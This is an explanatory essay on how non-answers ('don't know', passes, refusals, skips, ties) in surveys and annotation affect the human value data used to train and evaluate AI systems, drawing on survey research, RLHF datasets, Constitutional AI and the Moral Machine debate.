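# How to treat "don't know" answers, refusals and skipped questions when eliciting human values for AI

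## Kinds of non-answer and where they enter AI development

Companies that build AI systems use surveys, online consultations and paid rating of AI outputs to ask people how those systems should behave. Some people say "don't know", pass, refuse or skip the question. The developer has to decide how to treat these non-answers, and the decision can change the result.

Suppose 100 people vote on the statement "An AI chatbot should correct users who say something false", and 35 agree, 25 disagree and 40 pass. A developer who drops the passes reports 58% support (35 of 60), while one who includes them in the denominator reports 35% (35 of 100). Both calculations are correct, but only the first gives a majority in favour. To choose between them, a developer has to form some view of what the 40 people meant by passing, and can't get that from the votes alone.

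### What counts as a non-answer

A non-answer is a missing response or one in which the person does not pick a substantive option. Six kinds come up often when developers ask people about AI.

| Non-answer | What the person does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" | Reports having no answer to give | One answer |
| Pass | Chooses the third option, beside agree and disagree, on a public voting platform | One vote |
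| Refusal | Declines to answer a question | One answer |
| Skip | Moves on without labelling an item in an annotation task | One label |
| Breaking off | Starts, then stops for good partway through | Everything after that point |
| Never taking part | Receives an invitation and does not take it up | Everything |

Survey researchers mainly classify nonresponse by how much is missing. *Item nonresponse* means that a participant gives no substantive answer to a particular question. *Unit nonresponse* means that an invited person does not take part at all. The 40 passes in the example are item nonresponse. If the developer had to invite 500 people to get those 100 voters, the other 400 are unit nonresponse, and they are missing from the percentages whether or not the passes are kept in the denominator.

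Breaking off partway falls between unit and item nonresponse, and researchers classify it by convention. According to the survey methodologist de Leeuw (1999) in *Prevention Is the Better Cure*, they usually treat an early break-off as unit nonresponse and a late one as item nonresponse on the remaining questions. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) gives example cut-offs in its *Standard Definitions* (2023). In one of them, a person who answers more than 80% of the questions counts as a complete interview, a person who answers 50% to 80% counts as a partial one, and a person who answers fewer has broken off, which AAPOR classes as a type of refusal. Researchers may set other cut-offs, but they have to do so before they collect the data, so that they cannot choose the ones that give the result they like.

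In the textbook distinction, people say "don't know" when they cannot answer and refuse when they will not. Grönemann (2024), in *How to Reduce Item Nonresponse in Face-to-Face Surveys*, attributes most refusals to people who have an answer, or could form one, but decide it is too private to share. "Don't know" more often comes from people who have nothing to report. But Grönemann pools the two, because questions that demand more mental effort also draw more refusals, and because "don't know" can be a polite way to refuse. Whether a non-answer is recorded as "don't know" or as a refusal is therefore only weak evidence of the reason behind it.

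A pass is even vaguer. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 US adults vote on rules for an AI chatbot through Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements. The third button was labelled "Pass / Unsure". The researchers took passes as a sign of neutrality or indecision, which is a reasonable guess, but it was also the only button for participants who found a statement badly worded or just wanted to see the next one.

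Some gaps in a dataset are not non-answers, because the person never saw the question. That consultation held 275 statements after moderation, and the participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but 34 is the average per submitted statement.) Most people therefore never voted on most statements, in many cases because the platform had not shown them. De Leeuw calls data "missing by design" when the researcher decides that certain people will not get certain questions. When Huang and colleagues charted the votes, they separated people who had not seen a statement from those who had passed on it.

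A middle answer also counts as an answer. Suppose the question is whether an AI system should put the user's wishes or other people's interests first when the two conflict. 35 people choose the user, 25 choose other people, and 40 choose "treat both equally". The counts match the earlier example, but here the 40 have taken a position. A developer who discards them as undecided and reports 58% for the user has left out the most popular answer. The opposite mistake is to count "don't know" as "treat both equally", which overstates support for equal treatment. De Leeuw advises offering a neutral middle category only on a scale with two opposite ends, such as agree and disagree, because the middle is meaningful only on such a scale.

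Even a plain "don't know" is sometimes a substantive result. In de Leeuw's example, "don't know" is a meaningful reply to a pre-election question about how someone will vote, but in reply to a question about income it carries no information and counts as missing. On this view, whether an answer is missing depends on how the researcher interprets it, given the goal of the study. For example, if an AI developer wants to learn whether the public has a settled view of a chatbot rule, 40 "don't know" answers are a finding, but they are missing data if the developer wants to know how those 40 people would vote when they had to choose.

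### Three routes from people to AI systems

Annotation is the most direct route. Developers pay people, called annotators, to judge AI outputs. An annotator usually reads a prompt and two possible responses and chooses the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, which learns to score responses so that those annotators preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If an annotator skips a pair, it adds nothing to the reward model's training data. If an annotator finds the two responses equally good but the form has no option for a tie, they have to choose anyway, and the developer records a nearly random choice as a preference.

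Ties can also drop out at the testing stage. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from members of the public for judging AI responses and used them to score new responses. The response with the higher score was also the one a person ranked higher in a little over 60% of pairs, excluding pairs the person had tied. That is a fair test of the scores, but it doesn't measure how often people had no preference.

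In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue from survey theory that collecting more data reduces random sampling error but doesn't remove the distortion from item and unit nonresponse. In the opening example, if 100,000 people voted in the same proportions as the first 100, dropping the passes would still give 58%, only with a much smaller margin of error.

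Surveys are also used to evaluate AI models during development. Researchers ask a language model multiple-choice questions from an existing opinion poll and compare its answers with those people gave. One widely used benchmark, OpinionQA, draws on Pew Research Center surveys of the US public. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that OpinionQA scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model's answers are more similar to those of a particular demographic group. The survey answers are not used to train the model, although a developer may well change the model after seeing the score. Non-answers can occur on both sides of the comparison, since people can say "don't know" and a model can refuse to give an opinion. Whoever calculates the score has to decide whether a model that refuses 40% of the time should count as similar to a public in which 40% said "don't know".

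The third route is through written principles. *Constitutional AI* is a training method from the AI company Anthropic that starts from a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language. In the central step, as Anthropic describes it, a grader model compares two possible responses to each prompt in a database and picks the one that better fits a given principle. These choices help train a preference model, which serves as the reward model in the rest of the process. Human judgment therefore enters mainly through the choice and wording of the principles, although Anthropic also used human feedback to train for helpfulness.

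The developer usually writes the principles, but Huang and colleagues let the public do much of the writing. They kept the statements with the broadest agreement across groups of voters and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". When an annotator skips a comparison, the developer loses one data point among many thousands. In Huang and colleagues' process, how passes are treated can decide whether a principle enters training at all, and one that does can affect many comparisons.

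The same experiment screened out people who knew little about generative AI, because such participants had been confused in pilot runs and submitted off-topic statements. The researchers assumed that this would not bias the sample too much, since a majority of Americans had by then heard of or used ChatGPT. But roughly four in ten had not, and they seem likely to include many of the people who would have passed or said "don't know". AAPOR classes people screened out in advance as ineligible, not as nonrespondents, so a study could have a perfect response rate and still miss them.

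OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) combined rankings of responses with written rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI's researchers, partly with the help of an AI model, compared these rankings with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, and turned disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some of them after internal review. The participants never voted on the proposals, so there were no passes to count, and any ties or gaps were in the earlier rankings.

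Some AI constitutions are written without a public vote. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer document that also gives the reasons behind them. It sought feedback on the document from outside experts and from earlier versions of its model, Claude.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend explicit principles as an alternative to learning from observed human behaviour, partly because such observations are biased. Their case is strongest when the principles come from argument, since nonresponse can again affect the result if a public vote decides which principles are chosen.

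### Why an answer is missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which data go missing, according to what the gap depends on. The everyday examples here are de Leeuw's.

Data are *missing completely at random* when a gap is unrelated to the answer or to anything else about the person, as when someone skips a question by mistake. The remaining answers are then a fair sample of the answers everyone would have given.

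Answers are *missing at random* when the chance that one is missing depends on things the researcher recorded and, once those are accounted for, not on the answer itself. The name is confusing because the gaps follow a pattern. For example, older respondents may have more trouble remembering an event and so leave more blanks. If people of the same age have similar answers to give whether or not they leave a blank, a researcher who recorded age can make comparisons within age groups.

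Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for the respondent's recorded traits. The standard example is a heavy drinker who says "don't know" to a question about alcohol because the true answer is embarrassing.

How well the 58% estimates support among all 100 people depends on the mechanism. If a faulty button turned 40 votes into passes regardless of who was voting or how, 58% is still a good estimate. If older voters passed more often and are also less keen on the statement, 58% is too high, but a developer who recorded age can correct for it. In the worst case, many people passed because they disagreed and did not want to say so. Then 58% is again too high, and the developer could not detect this from the 60 remaining votes.

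Whether a non-answer belongs to the second case or the third depends partly on what the researchers recorded. Huang and colleagues relied on a survey company's tools for demographic information and could not include race. If people of different races passed at different rates and also held different views, adjusting for the recorded age, gender, income and location might not remove the error. Researchers also cannot distinguish the two cases from the data alone, because the test would require the missing answers.

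All three mechanisms also assume that the missing answer exists. That is a safe assumption for alcohol, since the drinker did drink some amount, even if they didn't report it. It is much less safe for a question about how a chatbot should behave, which many people may never have considered. Some of the 40 who passed may have withheld a view, but others may have none, and a developer who treats their passes as missing votes assigns them opinions they do not hold.

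## Working out what a non-answer means

People answer "don't know" for at least ten reasons, and how a developer should count the answer depends on the reason. The table illustrates each reason with a made-up remark about a question that offers two options for how a chatbot should behave.

| Reason for declining | What the person might say | What it implies for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "I don't know what the chatbot would actually do" | They may form a view after an explanation, and today's votes don't show which |
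| No opinion | "I've never thought about it" | There is no hidden vote to recover, so the share belongs in the results as it is |
| Indifference | "Either is fine" | Half a vote for each option is fair |
| Options too different to compare | "They're good in different ways" | Half a vote each wrongly treats the options as exactly equal |
| Conflict between values | "I want it to be honest, but also kind" | The person cares about the outcome and may want a rule with conditions |
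| Dislike of both options | "I wouldn't accept either" | This is a vote against each option, and the question needs a third |
| Objection to the question | "A chatbot shouldn't be doing this at all" | Dropping the person hides opposition |
| Distrust of the asker | "You'll do what you like anyway" | A view may exist, and dropping it biases the result if distrustful people think differently |
| Unwillingness to be responsible | "That isn't for me to decide" | The person may lean one way but wants someone else to choose |
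| Low effort | "Next, please" | Dropping the person is safe only if hurried people hold the same views as everyone else |

Survey researchers have mostly tried to separate two of these states, having no opinion and being ambivalent (pulled both ways). *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviewed the early attempts. In a US survey on wind energy, interviewers judged 45% of the people who said "don't know" to be ambivalent. In a study of Taiwanese women's views on abortion, researchers compared each "don't know" with the woman's other answers and classed 76% as ambivalent. The 1956 US election study let people choose between having no opinion and "not sure, it depends", and only 34% of non-answers were ambivalent. The share varies so much with the topic and the method that a developer can't rely on a typical figure.

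Smith also lists people who say "don't know" because they lack the confidence to state a view or want to avoid further questions. Others hold an unpopular view and say "don't know" because it is less embarrassing than admitting the view and less dishonest than denying it, so their answers are missing not at random.

### Indifference and hard comparisons

Splitting undecided votes evenly makes sense if undecided people are indifferent. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 could choose to flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. Over 15 questions, the first group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient in each pair, 74 for the other, and 275 for the coin flip.

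Dropping the coin flips gives the popular patients 89% of the vote, and splitting them evenly gives 77%. The popular patients got 83% in the forced-choice group, so neither method reproduced that result. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip votes would have gone to the popular patient in a forced choice, which means many people who chose the coin flip leaned one way. But someone can lean towards one patient and still sincerely think that a coin should decide, so this doesn't make the forced choice the better measure.

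McElfresh and colleagues draw other explanations from psychology and economics and turn several into mathematical models. People may decline to choose because neither option is good enough, because both are very attractive, or because each is better than the other in some respect. In moral cases, they may not want to "play god".

McElfresh and colleagues also list what philosophers call *parity* under differences too small to notice, but Ruth Chang, who introduced the idea, meant something else by it. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. A stock example is comparing Mozart with Michelangelo. According to the summary in *Parity and Comparability*, her argument has three parts, which a chatbot example can illustrate.

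An annotator might be unable to rank two responses to a user's weak business plan, one blunt and precise, the other gentle and encouraging. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a small spelling mistake in the blunt response would make it the better one. But the annotator would probably find the choice just as hard after the correction. Chang concludes from cases like this, in what she calls the Small-Improvement Argument, that the options were never equal.

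Chang uses the second part, the Chaining Argument, to argue that the two responses are still comparable. The argument starts with a terrible gentle response, clearly worse than the blunt one, which is improved in tiny steps until it becomes the original gentle response. Chang holds that no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the final pair must be comparable too. In the third part, she argues that such cases don't simply come from the vagueness of words like "better".

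Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the second part resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. "Comparable with" may be vague in the same way as "heap", and Elson finds Chang's defence against this objection unsuccessful. A developer doesn't have to settle the dispute. If the first part is right, the options are not equal, so giving each half a vote misdescribes the annotator's view, whether the options are on a par or incomparable.

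The distinction also matters when a developer combines several people's answers. Under the Pareto principle, which is common in ethics, an option is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out that many writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse", which can lead to a circular ranking when there is parity. Suppose Ann prefers response A to B, Ben prefers B to C, and Cara prefers C to A, and none of them can rank the remaining response against the other two. Under the looser wording, the one person with a preference decides each pair, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Indifference could not produce this circle, because if Ann found C exactly equal to both A and B, she would have to find A and B equal as well.

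### Objections and protest answers

Environmental economists have long had to deal with people who reject a question. In *contingent valuation*, researchers ask what people would pay for a public good that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. When someone answers zero, the researchers ask why. The answer is a true zero if the person can't afford to pay or doesn't care about the river. But some people answer zero because they think the polluter should pay or doubt that the money would reach the river. This is called a *protest answer*, and the person giving it may value the river highly.

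How analysts treat protest answers can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that 60 of 100 people would pay $20 each, 15 give true zeros and 25 give protest zeros. The average is $12 with everyone included and $16 without the protesters.

Analysts who remove protest zeros argue that these answers don't measure what the river is worth to the people who gave them. Others reply that protesters would vote against the payment in a real referendum, so a study meant to predict such a vote should keep their answers. Removing them also makes the sample less representative if protesters differ from other people. The line between a protest zero and a true zero is partly the analyst's choice, because "I already pay enough tax" could mean that the person objects to the method of payment or that the river isn't worth any more money to them. Researchers often ask for reasons only from people who answered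 zero, so people who object but name a sum anyway stay in the data.

The same choice comes up when someone passes on every statement about how an AI companion should talk to children because they think children should not have one. Their passes are little help in choosing a tone of voice, so a developer who is sure to build the product might set them aside when making that choice. If the consultation is also meant to help decide whether to build the product, those passes are among its most important results.

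### Answers from people who have no opinion

The opposite error is to count an answer that has no opinion behind it, known as a *non-attitude*. Smith describes surveys that asked about obscure or invented laws, and between a quarter and a third of people took a side. One of the obscure laws was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many of those who supported it seem to have guessed from the name that it would curb inflation.

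The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that non-attitudes were common even on major political issues. He used a study in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and everyone else picks a side at random. Half of the random group will still pick the same side twice, so the total share who do so is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that share is 0.65, *s* is 0.30, which means that 70% of people had no real opinion.

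Converse's own version of this idea, the "black-and-white" model, makes two further predictions. Answers four years apart should agree as well as answers two years apart, because neither fixed opinions nor random answers become less consistent over time. And among people who switched sides between the first two interviews, the second answer should not help predict the third. Smith reports that the four-year correlations were typically as high as the two-year ones. The model fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in electric power and housing, almost perfectly and the others somewhat less well.

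Critics who reanalysed the interviews, including Pierce and Rose in 1974, Achen in 1975 and Erikson in 1979, concluded instead that most people had stable views but imprecise questions made their answers vary. This explanation makes much the same predictions as the earlier one. If each person has a fixed view and every interview adds new error, four-year agreement should again match two-year agreement.

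The people who switched don't settle the question either. Suppose someone has a fixed probability *p* of agreeing in any interview. Their chance of switching from agreeing to disagreeing is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as their chance of switching the other way. The direction of the switch therefore doesn't help us estimate *p* or predict the next answer, even if *p* differs from person to person and few people are answering at random.

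As further evidence, Converse noted that people who had raised an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to the standard question on it, so the question evidently worked for them. But those people may be better at making sense of a vague question. Smith concludes that hidden non-attitudes are real, but that opinions lie on a continuum from nonexistent to settled, with many weak ones in between.

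Later work also gives some support to both sides. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* found that reliability varied with features of the question, such as how fully the response options were labelled, and with the respondent. Older people and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. Questions that offered a "don't know" option were no more reliable than others. This counts against Converse's account, because the option should remove people who have no opinion and so make the remaining answers more reliable. But question formats tended to differ by topic, so differences between topics may have affected the comparison.

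When people without an opinion answer anyway, the effect on the overall result depends on whether they answer at random or follow a cue. Suppose 30 of 100 people have an opinion about a rule, and 24 of them (80%) agree with it. If the other 70 answer at random, about 35 of them also agree, and measured support falls to 59%. If they go by the rule's name, as many did with the Monetary Control Act, their errors no longer cancel out, and a reassuring name could produce a large majority for a rule that most people have no opinion about.

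### Inconsistent ratings of AI outputs

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, bring this dispute to AI training. They argue that before developers decide how to combine annotators' preferences, they should check that the annotators have any. To support this argument, they reanalysed two datasets. The first is from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The second is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

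Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of similar items inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a person's scores. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. However, the two responses differed in about half of the 136 PRISM pairs, so some of the gaps in scores may have been justified.

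They then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference, put together on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
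| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They tended to class a case as a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference about its content, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were put in that category. The paper is mainly concerned with value judgments, but only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. The evidence for absent opinions comes from small talk and simple facts.

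Some of the repeated scores also probably came from the same occasion, although Ghafouri and colleagues assume they all came from separate ones. From the second turn of a PRISM conversation onward, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side. One of the 44 cases is a reply about "tips on better investing your money", which scored 100 and 50. The model probably produced that text twice in one turn, since the same exchange is unlikely to have come up in two conversations. If so, the participant saw two identical replies and may have tried to pick a winner or never moved the second slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. Such scores are still poor training data, but they suggest low effort or a confusing task more than a changed opinion.

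PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, one person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme example, one annotator rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. But the average rating also dropped from 80 to 65 between those two requests, so annotators may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

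#### The 13-point gap and the effect of filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how consistently each PluriHarms annotator rated prompts within one harm theme, such as privacy. They divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance they would expect from an equally large random set of the same person's ratings, and counted annotators with a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the combined ratings towards permissiveness.

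But a consistent annotator's ratings should vary within a theme, because Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose one person rates five privacy prompts of increasing severity 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both use the whole scale across the dataset, the measure counts the first person, who is also stricter, as more consistent, although the second may be paying closer attention to severity. The measure could therefore link consistency with strictness even if everyone had a firm opinion.

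Ghafouri and colleagues also state in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix test, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped with the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure is close to 28 out of 150, so it may be the sum of these two counts, in which case the filter itself has a smaller effect. The test also lacks a comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would probably flip some borderline prompts too.

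Filtering out inconsistent annotators carries the same risk as dropping passes. They gave lower harm ratings, so removing them makes the remaining data stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove any one social group. It may still remove a point of view, which a developer could not restore by weighting the remaining annotators by age or education. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

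### Telling the reasons apart

The most direct way to find out why people declined to answer is to ask them, with a short list of reasons and a space for others. This can distinguish between dislike of both options, objections and missing information, which look identical in the votes. It works less well for detecting low effort, because a hurried person may tick the first reason listed, and for detecting distrust, because a distrustful person has little reason to explain themselves to the asker.

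Reasons also help with annotation. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that annotators' written explanations put disagreements in context but don't fully separate errors from real differences of opinion. They also want datasets to keep ties, which can stand for options of roughly equal value or for options that people can't compare. A single "tie" button records both the same way. Chang's first argument suggests separating them by slightly improving one option and asking again. An indifferent person should now prefer the improved option, while someone who found the options hard to compare may still be unable to choose.

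Repeating an item tests whether an answer is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. On a question with two options, a developer has to allow for answers that match by chance. In the calculation from Converse's figures, someone who repeats 80% of their answers may have real opinions on only 60% of the items. A developer can also repeat an item that someone passed on. Passing again suggests a lasting reason, while voting suggests that the person needed time or information. But a developer can't tell from a repeated item whether an unstable answer comes from an absent opinion, a weak one or a vague question, the same problem that stalled the dispute over Converse.

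Rewording an item shows whether the answer depends on the phrasing. If it does, the person may have formed a view on the spot, or the new wording may have changed the meaning, as perhaps happened with the reactor prompts. Neither repeating nor rewording an item will reveal that two people consistently understand a term in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. To detect such differences, researchers have to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

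Statistical models can give some information about what a "don't know" means without extra questions. *Latent Class Analysis of Survey Questions That Include Don't Know Responses* (1989) describes models that sort people into unobserved groups by their pattern of answers. They allow for four sources of "don't know": having no attitude, wavering, holding a position near the line between the options, and misunderstanding the question. The results depend on the model's assumptions about how each group answers.

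Response time is easy to record and useful for detecting when someone has passed on a statement without reading it, as when they pass on 60 words after one second. Longer times are hard to interpret, because a slow pass may come from a conflict between values, an unfamiliar word or a phone call. A quick pass isn't always careless, since someone who objects to the whole topic may need to read only the first few words.

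## Deciding whether to let people decline

A developer can avoid much of this interpretation by deciding in advance which options the form will have. If there is no way to decline, people without an opinion have to pick a side or leave, and the developer can't reliably separate their answers from the others afterwards. But some people who do have an opinion will decline if the form lets them, because it is easier than answering. Survey researchers have argued for decades about which error is worse.

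### The argument over "don't know"

Offering "don't know" spares people from making up opinions. For example, the share of people who took a side on the obscure and invented laws fell from about a third to about one in ten when the interviewer first gave them the chance to say they had no opinion.

The case against offering a "don't know" option comes mainly from the psychologist Jon Krosnick. To answer an attitude question carefully, a person has to work out what it means, recall what they know and feel about the topic, weigh it up and match the result to one of the options. *Satisficing* means giving a merely good-enough answer to save some of this effort. "Don't know" makes this easy because it looks honest and takes no thought. In Krosnick's view, many people who choose it could have reported a real opinion with a little more work.

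Both sides expect the option to produce more non-answers, especially on hard questions and from people who know less about the topic. They disagree about what the people who choose it would say without it. If these people have no opinion, they would probably guess or follow a cue, but if they are only saving effort, they would probably report real views and the balance of opinion would hardly change.

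In 1974 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran an experiment on this in the General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. The other half heard the same question plus the option to say they didn't have enough information about the courts. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) compares the results with those of a 1982 repeat. Each version of the question went to between 720 and 755 people.

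| Answer | 1974, no option | 1974, option | 1982, no option | 1982, option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not harshly enough | 77.9% | 60.3% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| Too harshly, or about right | 15.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| Don't know | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| "Not harshly enough" among people who took a side | 84% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

Offering "don't know" as an option roughly quadrupled those answers both times but barely changed the split among everyone else. Schuman and Presser called people who say "don't know" only when a question offers it *floaters*. Because people got one version or the other at random, a researcher can estimate how the floaters would otherwise have answered. In 1974 the option lowered "not harshly enough" by 17.6 percentage points and raised "don't know" by 22.2, so about 79% of the floaters (17.6 / 22.2) would have answered "not harshly enough", assuming the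 option didn't also move people from one side to the other. If the floaters had guessed at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

That result favours Krosnick, though not decisively. The floaters may have followed a cue, such as crime stories on the news, without having thought about their local courts. The extra ending was also about information rather than opinion, and someone can believe the courts are too soft while admitting they know little about them.

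In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues brought together nine experiments from three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often when they had little schooling, when they put little effort into the interview, and when the question came late in the questionnaire. The schooling pattern fits both accounts, but the other two look like satisficing, since people don't lose their opinions as an interview goes on. The researchers also found that leaving out the option made answers neither less consistent over time nor less responsive to a change in the question that ought to matter. This fits the earlier finding that questions with a "don't know" option were no more reliable than others.

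However, satisficing is only one reason for declining. *Scale-sensitive response behavior*, an article on survey design, repeats Krosnick and Fabrigar's 1997 list of reasons, which also includes having a neutral view when the form has no neutral option and being unsure what the points on a scale mean. A better form would help with both. Later studies of how a "don't know" option affects data quality have continued to conflict.

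### Online surveys

Many survey organisations followed Krosnick's advice and stopped offering a "don't know" option. But the 2002 paper used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, in which people could still tell the interviewer they didn't know, as 6.8% did on the courts question. Most AI developers collect answers online, where people have no interviewer to tell.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice on 4,810 US adults from an online panel. Participants said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and a random half had a "don't know" option. All participants were told at the start that they could skip any question. Those without the option skipped 10 questions out of 19,240, while those with it gave 2,868 non-answers, or 15%. Telling people they can skip is therefore not a substitute for showing them a "don't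 know" option. One participant who chose "don't know" on the estate tax was later asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

Offering the option lowered average support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of everyone asked, and it removed the majority on three of the eight questions. Among people who took a side, the balance shifted by only about one point on average, which could be chance. Whether the form includes the option therefore matters a great deal to a developer who requires support from most participants, and much less to one who reports percentages of those who answered.

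Some effects were larger than the average among the 18% of participants who knew least about politics. Without a "don't know" option, this group split about evenly on whether to keep the estate tax, but with the option, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. Elkjær and Wlezien attribute the even split to random guessing. Adding the option also shifted the group's answers by 5.6 points on an infrastructure law and 7.2 points on abortion. Both shifts changed whether the group appeared more or less supportive than the best-informed participants. The predicted pattern did not appear on three other questions, perhaps because people followed cues instead of guessing.

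People who could answer "don't know" were also surer of the answers they did give, most of all on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien argue that satisficing would not produce this difference, but it might. Weak opinions take more effort to report, so people who hold them may be more likely to save effort by answering "don't know".

On balance, leaving out the "don't know" option does little harm when people know the topic well, but more when they don't. Of the eight policies, the estate tax drew the most "don't know" answers (38.5%), while most of the others drew between 6% and 13%. A question about how a chatbot should handle conflicting instructions is probably closer in familiarity to the estate tax than to abortion.

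### The Moral Machine dispute

A form can also lack a substantive answer that many people would choose. In the same 1974 survey, 47% of people agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. When a different random group could choose between "men", "women" and "equally suited", only 33% chose men. Some of the difference may come from a habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out, since the second version had no statement to agree with.

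The same issue caused a dispute over the largest study of what people want from self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million decisions through a website. Users saw a car with failed brakes and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' age, gender, fitness and social status. Users could not choose to treat the two groups alike.

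For each factor, the researchers calculated a difference in probabilities. For age, it is

ΔPr = Pr(spared if young) − Pr(spared if elderly),

averaged over all the other factors. The result was 0.49, one of the three strongest preferences in the study, along with sparing humans over animals and sparing more lives. But an average like this can't show how many people hold the preference. If 49% of users always saved the young and 51% ignored age completely, ΔPr would also be 0.49. The figure is therefore compatible with a majority who think that age should not count.

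*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested what happens when people can ask for equal treatment. The study had 2,352 participants from the US and the UK, after excluding people who failed attention checks, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. Of these, 1,129 were randomly assigned to a forced choice, for example between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the forced-choice group, 87.7% saved women. In the other group, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

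Both numbers can be accurate. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, most of those who saved women would presumably have chosen equal treatment if that option had been available. They had a view about which group to save if they had to choose, much like the people in the kidney experiment who leaned towards one patient but preferred to flip a coin. A developer would therefore be wrong to read the 87.7% as public demand for cars that favour women.

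#### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that their users had no way to ask explicitly for equality. They pointed out that users who wanted to ignore age could have done so across the 13 scenarios, and that if millions had, age would have come out last among the nine factors. That is correct if nearly everyone ignores age, but the calculation above shows that ΔPr can still be large if only half do.

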